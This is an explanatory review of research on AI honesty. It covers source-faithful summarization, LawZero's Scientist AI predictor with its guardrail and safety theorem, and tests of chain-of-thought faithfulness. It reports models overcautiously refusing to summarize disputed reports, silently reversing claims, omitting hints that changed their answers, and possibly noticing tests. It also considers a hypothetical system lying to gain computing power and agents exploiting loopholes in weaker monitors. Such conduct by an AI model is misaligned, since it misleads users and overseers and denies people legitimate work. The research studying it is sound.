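Training a model to avoid harmful falsehoods can make it misreport documents that contain them. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short reports for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The reports in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. A model's summary of a report passed if it stated the claim unaltered, even if it added a separate disclaimer.

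All 22 models passed less often when they disagreed with the claim, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap tended to be wider for larger models. It was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version. Asking the 70B model to reason first widened its gap to 40.7 points.

Some of these failures, such as refusals, are easy to see. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the disputed reports and reversed the claim without warning in only 1.3%. The open model Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without warning in 46.9%, so its readers would have believed that the report said the opposite. Before training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model did this in 6.2%.

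Safety training explains only part of the problem. When the researchers trained a smaller model without safety data, its pass rate on safety topics rose by 7.5 points, but its overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. On mathematics and other factual claims, it departed from its sources slightly more, apparently because it relied more on its own knowledge. Silent reversals may be rare in everyday use. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models misreported between 37% and 46%, but nearly always by weakening the claim. They silently reversed the claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses.

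Telling models to report the source as written helped most of them but made five of fifteen worse. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim accurately and added a disclaimer, but the instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model's pass rate on social safety topics fell by 26.3 points. Making accurate summaries of disputed claims the preferred answers in the training pairs cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

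Truth and fidelity to a source conflict less than these results suggest, because a summary is a claim about what the document says. For example, the sentence "The town's web page lists the well as safe" is true even if the well is contaminated. The model can add that a laboratory report contradicts the page. If the user asks whether to drink the water, the model should answer "no".

The conflict is harder to avoid when the output has no room for a disclaimer, such as when software extracts one value from a patient's notes. Silently correcting that value would hide an error the doctor needs to know about. A better design returns the value as written and flags the suspected error in a separate field.

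### Matching the signal to the question

| Kind of question | Suitable training signal | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact somebody can verify, where a wrong answer is worse than none | Right answers, with credit for abstaining | Whether abstention changes with the stated threshold |
| A forecast or diagnosis whose outcome becomes known later | Brier rewards | Whether confidence separates right from wrong answers on new subjects |
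| A judgement without an answer key, about a concept the model knows well | Consistency between answers | Similar questions with known answers and a tempting distraction |
| An open conceptual question | Coverage of relevant considerations | Whether human experts find the conclusions better, as well as the lists longer |
| What a document claims | Preference for accurate reports with separate disclaimers | Pairs of documents that differ in one claim |
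| What the model itself did | Confessions | Cases where testers know whether the model misbehaved, including innocent ones |

Developers should generally use an answer key where one exists, since training for consistency can preserve an error that the model's answers share. For questions that nobody can check, they can still train the model on similar questions with known answers, but they have to test whether any improvement carries over.

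## Scientist AI, a predictor trained to explain claims instead of imitating them

People have written a great deal about questions that have no answer key, and much of it is wrong. Scientist AI is a proposal for learning from this writing without imitating it. In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. The fullest account is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026).

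They argue that both pretraining and training on approval can give a model goals that nobody chose, which they call implicit agency. For example, a model that imitates people may pick up their drive to protect themselves.

Their alternative is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05.

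### From "X" to "somebody said X"

Before training, a program rewrites the raw text in a step called epistemic contextualization. Every record becomes one of two kinds:

- A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act states that a particular source said something, and includes the place and date.

Most text is converted into communication acts, which are records that someone made a claim. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the claim appeared in the Society's FAQ in 2025. That record is true whether or not the Earth accelerates upward. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would choose the format for each data source as a whole, so nobody would have to judge each statement individually.

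Training on these records alone could produce a model that can only predict who says what. The design therefore requires the Predictor to estimate the probability that each claim is true and to use that estimate in explaining why somebody made the claim.

The contaminated well can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that 70% of wells are safe, a laboratory reports that this one is contaminated, and the town's web page lists it as safe. Suppose also that the two sources make mistakes independently.

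| | If contaminated | If safe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before hearing from either source | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Chance that the laboratory reports contamination | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the town's page says "safe" | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Product of the three | 0.171 | 0.0315 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the well is contaminated is 0.171 / (0.171 + 0.0315), or about 84%. The laboratory's report counts for much more than the town's page because its result depends heavily on whether the well is contaminated, while the page would probably read "safe" either way.

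Suppose ten other websites repeat the town's claim. If the Predictor treated them as independent sources, each as reliable as the town's page, the probability of contamination would fall to 9%. If it worked out that they had all copied the page, the probability would stay at 84%. The Predictor therefore has to explain why sources agree instead of just counting them.

The Predictor has to learn both the facts and how reliable the sources are. Where measurements exist, it can compare a source's claims with them. In politics or psychology, where there are few measurements, it has to rely more on how well a claim fits everything else it has learned. It also learns from the factual records what the factual format means, so people can later use that format to ask about subjects on which the data contain only claims. Bengio said that a Scientist AI couldn't be trained without any verified facts.

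### The training target

Let D be the full set of rewritten records. For a statement y in context x, the Predictor Q should give the posterior probability, which is the probability after taking all the records into account:

Q(y | x) = P(y | x, D)

The calculation starts from a prior, which assigns initial probabilities to different causal models of the world and favors models with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every question, but they don't give a formula for it. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic dataset, so training would have to approach it by reducing inconsistencies among the Predictor's probabilities and between those probabilities and the records.

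They call a Predictor honest if its answers approximate this posterior and don't depend on the effects those answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example if its records are misleading.

### Hypotheses as explanations

The Predictor can answer directly or with help from a second component, the Explainer, which proposes hypotheses relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each hypothesis is, and the system averages over the possibilities.

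For the well, the Explainer might propose that the laboratory mixed up its samples. Suppose the Predictor gives this a 10% chance. If it happened, the town's page is the only useful evidence left, and the chance of contamination is 22%. If it didn't, the chance is 91%. The answer is then

0.1 × 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.91 ≈ 0.84

A user can read the hypothesis and ask the laboratory whether it mixed up the samples. The explanation is also part of the calculation, unlike a justification that a chatbot writes after answering. But it is only partial, because the reason for the 10% remains inside the network. Direct answers don't include any hypotheses.

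### No reward for the effects of a prediction

A system that earns rewards for accurate forecasts can improve its score by changing the world. LawZero compares this to a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. In Bengio's more alarming example, a system lies now to get more computing power or make the world simpler, so that its later predictions come true.

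Scientist AI prohibits this with a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Developers may not reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or are expected to cause, once people use it. They may train it to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, and add observed consequences to the dataset for a later training run. But choosing between versions by their accuracy after release, or by which one customers liked best, would break the rule.

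Announcing a forecast can make it true. If announcing that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning would make the chance 60%, and announcing 40% would make it 40%, either forecast would be accurate. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each announcement, and separate code chooses which forecast to announce, using written rules that people can inspect.

That code also runs a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the chance at 55%. The guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and gets 30%. It compares this with the chance of harm if the system gave no answer, and withholds the figure because the increase is too large.

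### The safety theorem

Training could still produce a bad Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, and prove that at every step of training

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

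R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C limits how much training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof assumes that such a C exists and then takes only a few lines. It is harder to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue for this but don't claim to prove it.

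They argue that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To let the chatbot severely harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each user as safe, which is 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. C should be small because training never rewards the harm, so it doesn't directly favor Predictors that would allow it.

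The weak point is that R is tiny only if the errors aren't strongly linked, and a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that gradual encouragement is harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that reason. If the errors always occurred together, the share would be 1%. The theorem itself doesn't assume that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative. They also reply that a misunderstanding like the one about gradual encouragement would tend to conflict with other things the Predictor has learned, which would raise its loss. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

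Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Sampling random networks wouldn't help much, since their loss is almost never as low as a trained network's.

They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. If the Predictor is close enough to the posterior, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, the real system will be safe too. The result doesn't cover Predictors that are still far from the posterior.

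LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case resting on assumptions, with no absolute guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover:

- people who use accurate predictions to do harm;
- isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- hazards that the data don't reveal, because the theorem uses the posterior to judge what is dangerous;
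- a prior or dataset that somebody has designed to steer the answers;
- questions written to trick the system;
- agents built on the Predictor, or several Predictors interacting.

It also leaves developers to check that many answers, each safe enough to release, don't add up to a serious risk.

### Would the assumptions hold in a real network?

The data step works only if the Predictor learns that "X is true" means more than "well-informed people say X". Otherwise it would resemble the human simulator in the vault example, which reports what a person would believe. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the intended meaning because one fact can explain many claims, measurements and contradictions, which gives a shorter description of the data.

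Evidence from ordinary language models suggests that this may fail when the falsehoods are consistent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability it assigned to the correct and possible wrong solutions.

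When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes, so the models showed no preference for the truth. It fell below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter. The correct solution did beat one other false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication.

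Krestnikov didn't test the Scientist AI objective, and a real dataset would include measurements that contradict many false theories. The results are more worrying for subjects where the data contain only claims, because a consistent set of false beliefs might explain those claims about as well as the truth does.

Hidden goals are another concern. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the consequences of the plan succeeding haven't been thought through and that it would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network could hold beliefs that never appear in its stated hypotheses, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They argue that a hidden goal could cause serious harm only by producing coordinated errors, so the risk again depends on whether C and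 R are small.

### Cost and timing

Scientist AI could use the same network designs and much the same raw text as current models. If it had to be as capable as the agent it monitored, it would roughly double the computation needed. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail could need less because it specializes in predicting harm. But he warned that an agent might find loopholes in a less capable monitor, so it may be hard to reduce the computation when monitoring the strongest agents.

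A full agent built on these principles would need about as much computing power as the leading models. Bengio thinks a proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a full-scale model would cost billions. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, so it could afford a proof of concept but not a full-scale model.

Continuing to train an existing language model on the rewritten data with the new objective would cost less than training a new one. Bengio expects this could produce a guardrail quickly, but the safety argument requires training from scratch. The agent version might take "more years than months". The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version most likely to be ready in time. Bengio accepts this and sees the early guardrail as a way to reduce risk while work on the stronger version continues.

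Bengio also expects Scientist AI to reason better than current models, because it would learn causes and check its hypotheses against one another. Critics have long worried that a pure predictor would fall behind systems that can run experiments. He responds that separate code could choose experiments using the Predictor's estimates of how informative each would be, subject to the guardrail. Neither claim has experimental support yet.

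### Experiments so far

There are very few experimental results on Scientist AI. The 2026 paper on the safety theorem reports none, and in November 2026 Be Giant described Scientist AI as still under construction. The only experimental study on LawZero's research page late that month tested whether existing language models, not Scientist AI, can detect noise added to their activations.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that in LawZero's early work, fine-tuning open models on almost anything lowered their benchmark scores, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to the benchmarks. These drops will make it harder to tell whether the new objective itself reduces a model's abilities.

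LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune a larger model and measure whether deception falls as training continues.

Bengio and colleagues also propose asking a prototype about the same claim in both formats, and checking whether its answers stay the same when the claim is paraphrased or translated. The most informative questions would be those where most people believe a falsehood, the testers know the truth, and the training data contain only claims. A working Predictor should give the popular answer when asked what most people would say, and a different answer when asked what is true.

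## Testing whether an explanation gives the real reasons for an answer

Scientist AI's hypotheses would be part of its calculation, but an ordinary language model can write an explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer. Nobody has a list of the answer's true causes to compare the explanation with. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats all existing measures of faithfulness as proxies.

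A tester can still check what an explanation implies. If a model called a well unsafe because of the laboratory report, its answer should change when she edits the report.

### Planting a hint

In the hint test, which Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, the tester knows one cause of the answer because she put it there:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question several times and note its usual answer.
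2. Ask again with a hint toward a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)".
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to B.
4. Count how many of its explanations for those answers mention the hint.

Suppose the hint changes 300 of 1,000 answers, and the explanations for 120 of those 300 mention the hint. The score is 120/300, or 40%. The other 700 questions don't count because the hint didn't change their answers.

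The test only works on models whose answers change in response to hints. In *Lie to Me* (2026), hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers on average across 12 open models, which leaves plenty of cases to score. Leading models now ignore most hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). In a summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

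Testers should also include questions where the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by always citing the hint as the reason. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 conversations in which a user stated an opinion and another model then gave its verdict on a personal dispute. When they asked why the other model had reached its verdict, Claude named the user's opinion every time, although the opinion had made no difference in half the cases.

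A low score on the hint test shows that explanations leave out a cause, but the causes they do give may be real. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a model that, after a hint, reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, and reasoned from there to the hinted answer. The written steps may well have produced the answer, but they don't explain why the model chose such a strained reading. *Thought Branches* (2025) looks for the point where a hint takes effect by having the model continue its reasoning many times from different places in it.

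### Editing the reasoning

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so a tester can change it and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer, to see whether the model had already settled on it.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, to see whether it was using what it had written.
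- They reworded the reasoning, in case the model was hiding information in its choice of words.
- They replaced the reasoning with dots, in case the model needed only the extra computation.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of its original 7.2%, so it was clearly using the written reasoning.

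Cutting a 2023 model's written reasoning short changed its answers to over 60% of algebra problems but under 10% of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any written reasoning, so this test partly measures whether a model needs to write its reasoning down.

Lanham and colleagues intended each test to rule out one kind of failure, not to prove that reasoning is faithful. A model can depend on its written reasoning and still leave out something that shaped it. It can also settle on an answer first and then accurately describe how it got there. Mayne and colleagues therefore distinguish an explanation that describes the model's reasoning from one that helped cause the answer. Tests that edit the reasoning measure only whether it helped cause the answer, so they can't assess an explanation that the model writes after answering.

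Checking that a model's reasoning agrees with its answer isn't enough. *RFEval* (2026) found that two open models' reasoning was highly consistent with their answers when nobody altered it, but the models' faithfulness scores were much lower when the researchers did.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's answers to related questions after seeing its explanation for one answer. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. A reader would expect a different answer for a similar but younger patient, and a tester can check this by asking the model about such a patient.

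Mayne and colleagues turn this into a score. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question. It predicts the answer to the altered question, once with the explanation and once without. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

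If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of its 30 mistakes per 100 questions, so NSG is 9/30 = 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the predictor. The score becomes unstable when prediction is already easy. If accuracy without explanations is 95%, one extra percentage point raises NSG by 0.2.

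The result also depends on how the tester alters the questions. Artificial edits can produce medically impossible patients, and questions very different from the original test the predictor's knowledge of the world. Mayne and colleagues instead paired real records that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. They used 7,000 pairs from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. The 18 models they tested scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

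A model that sometimes changes its answer at random can't get a perfect score, however good its explanations are. The researchers estimated this limit by asking two models the same questions many times. Qwen3-32B scored 0.36, where the estimated limit was 0.78, and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.35, where it was 0.91. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from a perfect score.

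They also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT, that had given the same answer. This lowered NSG by only 0.02 to 0.04, so most of the gain came from reasons that another model could supply. Those reasons may still be faithful, since different models may judge patients by similar criteria. But a good score isn't strong evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself.

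Explanations that score well on average can still include some that are seriously misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

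### Experiments built from ordinary prompts

The hint test covers causes chosen by the tester, and NSG has mostly covered tidy records with a yes-or-no answer. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test explanations of odd things that models do in ordinary use. Their program, CHIVE, builds experiments in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
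2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior that appears in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit it collects 30 new responses, and another model counts how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were the main cause. Showing the function without the surrounding code made almost no difference.

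The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would substantially change the behavior. They counted the claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points, and left out results in between. They didn't use the agent's written explanations to decide which claims were true, because those explanations may be partly wrong.

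They then tested whether three interpretability tools, which translate a model's activations into something people can read, helped a predictor tell true claims from false ones:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of each activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

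The predictor saw the conversation and could use one tool up to five times. The table gives AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
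| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini much worse. Using more tool calls, better prompts or a different target model didn't change this.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, which led the predictor to the wrong cause.

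These tools have done well at finding hidden behavior that researchers trained into a model. Such behavior often shows up in the activations as a concept missing from the prompt, whereas the cause of ordinary behavior is usually in the prompt. The null result also applies only to tools that read activations. The researchers did not let the predictor change the activations, because that would be close to running the experiment itself.

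Anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment and doesn't need a tool to predict the result. The tools matter most where no edit can isolate a possible reason, such as when a model may have suspected a test without mentioning it. Their failure on questions with known answers is a reason to trust them less in such cases.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. Their predictions improved substantially, including on hint tests they hadn't trained on, and were about as accurate as those of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But in a separate comparison of two small models trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behavior as accurately as its own. The training seems to have taught the models about behavior without giving them special access to their own workings.

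Training the Qwen models to write explanations worked less well. Before training, their explanations didn't help any predictor. The explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study did help, perhaps because a verdict on a patient record is easier to explain than unusual behavior. After training, the Qwen models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which already predicted well from the conversation alone. So whether an explanation appears to help can depend on the predictor.

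### Testing the tests

A faithfulness test can be wrong. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. A coin flip would have a diagnosticity of 0.5.

Measuring diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations where researchers know which one is more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such pairs by editing the model. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, write that Zaman and Srivastava found that prominent measures often fail to beat random baselines.

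Angdembay and colleagues used human labels to test a score calculated by removing each reasoning step in turn and measuring how much the probability of the model's answer changes. A larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. On 633 examples from two open models, the score ranked faithful reasoning above unfaithful reasoning 35% of the time, which is worse than chance.

They suggest that removing one step changes little when a model has really solved a problem, because it can fill in the missing step, whereas a model that has built an argument for an answer it couldn't otherwise reach depends on every step. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar reversal, in which the more faithful of two models changed its answers less when the whole chain of thought was removed.

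Labeling every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.70, better than any of the automatic scores. A test can therefore score well just by detecting wrong answers. When Angdembay and colleagues looked at wrong answers separately, none of the automatic scores clearly beat chance. GPT-4o mini, prompted to judge the reasoning, did better, with an AUROC of 0.77 overall, 0.83 on right answers and 0.64 on wrong ones.

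But the human labels are a weak standard. The annotators couldn't see the causes of an answer either, and probably knew whether it was right. The judge may have agreed with them because it responded to the same suspicious wording. Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a hint experiment that didn't rely on annotators. However, the genuine reasoning in that experiment came from problems the model could already solve, which makes small changes likely. The results are good evidence against using step removal as a general measure of faithfulness, and weaker evidence that a judge can replace it.

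*SIFT* (2026) proposes that a detector of unfaithful reasoning should keep the same verdict after harmless rewording and change it when the reasoning's faithfulness changes. These two requirements resemble Nozick's conditions.

### Random variation between runs

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests are unsuitable for language models. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its answer. An edited prompt may also be so unnatural that the model behaves oddly. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the edited feature mattered.

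The objection is serious for tests that ask each question once. In Angdembay and colleagues' hint experiment, models got problems wrong, then got them right after a hint toward the correct answer. When the researchers asked again without the hint, the models solved 59% of those problems. Many of the explanations may have left out the hint because it hadn't mattered. Hints toward a wrong answer should reduce this problem, because a model is less likely to reach one particular wrong answer by chance.

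Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They also repeated an earlier study that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style. When they compared the changes in gender and style with paraphrases that altered as many words, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect, and none of the five involved gender.

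Asking each question many times doesn't solve this by itself. In the repeated study, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than random variation between runs would produce, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than a paraphrase produced. A tester needs both repeated runs and a paraphrase of similar size as a control.

With these controls, tests can still detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues asked a small model "Is this patient male?", changing the patient's gender changed 87% of its answers. Comparing probabilities can reveal effects too small to change many answers. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the probability Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" relative to "nurse", but rarely changed its answer. Many commercial models don't give testers these probabilities, so testers have to estimate them from repeated answers.

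### Choosing a test

| Claim to test | Suitable test | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| The model admits when a certain influence, such as a user's opinion, changes its answer | Hints, including ones that make no difference | That it would admit other influences |
| The answer depends on the written reasoning | Several kinds of edits to the reasoning | That the reasoning is complete |
| Explanations help people predict the model's answers to similar questions | NSG, compared with another model's explanations | That any particular explanation is faithful |
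| A feature of the prompt caused a certain behavior | Repeated runs with the feature changed, and with a paraphrase | How the feature had its effect inside the model |
| A detector can find unfaithful explanations | Cases with known causes, with right and wrong answers scored separately | That it works on other kinds of causes |

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for the next thousand wells should start with NSG, using altered laboratory reports from real wells. If she is especially worried about flattery, she should also add hints that state users' opinions.

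If a model has a reason to hide its motives, passing any of these tests is weak evidence that its explanations give its real reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested models with no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and say it is unknown how far such results apply to models that try to hide their reasons. They also occasionally saw signs that a model had noticed it was being tested, and such a model might explain itself more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

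## Explanations in the model's own words

A language model can give its reasons before it answers, in a chain of thought that can help produce the answer. It can also give them afterwards, when somebody asks "why?", in a self-explanation that can only describe what produced the answer. Tests of both kinds have given seemingly contradictory results. Models often fail to mention something that changed their answer, yet what they write helps people predict what they will do next.

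### What would make each kind faithful

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its example is a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model calculates the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

- Relevance: each written step affects the answer. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is decoration.
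- Dependence: the answer comes from the written reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies the 32 without mentioning where it came from. The steps about the triangle then didn't decide the answer.
- Completeness: the text includes every important cause, though it needn't list every internal computation.
- Soundness: the steps follow correct rules. Barez and colleagues apply this one less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

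A chain of thought can meet the dependence condition because it feeds into the answer, but nothing in the process makes the text complete.

A self-explanation can be faithful only if the model has information about why it answered as it did. It could get this from the activations it computed while answering, which remain available while it writes the explanation. It could also infer a likely reason from the question and its answer, as any other model could. Most of the value of current self-explanations seems to come from this kind of inference, since Mayne and colleagues found that another model's explanations were almost as helpful for predicting a model's behavior as its own. They take the small advantage of self-explanations as a sign of self-knowledge.

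### What models leave out

The best-known early evidence is from 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. They put the correct option in the same position in every example question in the prompt, and the models often picked that position on the next question too. According to Barez and colleagues, this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations gave reasons for the wrong option without ever mentioning the pattern.

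Training models to reason at length helped only partly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put a suggested answer into the prompt and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These models are now old, and Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Even so, a reader relying on the chain of thought to reveal outside influences would have missed most of them.

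The written steps can also leave out corrections. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right perimeter. Nothing in the text explains the change, so the model must have got the 13 from a computation it didn't write down.

In a larger test from December 2025, Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models exam questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a tag marking it as verified or a remark that a usually correct user believed it. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials when given an ordinary instruction to think step by step. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Claude Opus 4, 21.4% for Grok 4, 32.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

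The 20.7% figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect, so it isn't a rate of faithfulness. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the hint was still in the prompt when the models got this follow-up question, so a "yes" shows only that a model can find the hint when asked, not that it was aware of the hint while answering the original question.

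In a further test of seven kinds of hint on some of the models, hints about a user's belief changed answers most often, in 45.5% of trials, but the models mentioned them in only 43.6%, compared with 71.8% for appeals to a textbook. This is a concern for anyone worried about sycophancy, because the models mentioned the user's belief less often than the textbook even though it changed their answers more often.

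Mehta found that ordering models to report any hints raised the mention rate to 100%, but the models were also counted as reporting hints in 68.2% of control questions that had none. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the models followed the hints more often. The false-alarm rate may be too high, because a program counted mentions by looking for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also appear in "I notice no hints". The loss of accuracy doesn't depend on that program and is reason enough not to use the instruction routinely.

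### Reports about the model's own state

People also ask models how a task is going, and models answer with remarks like "I'm stuck" or "I feel more confident now". In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether such reports follow the facts. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected each attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model rated its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

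Some runs included a tool whose description promised to clear internal caches and return the system to a neutral state. It did nothing, and the task stayed impossible. Yet the ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points right after a model used it:

| Model | Change in reported strain |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 |

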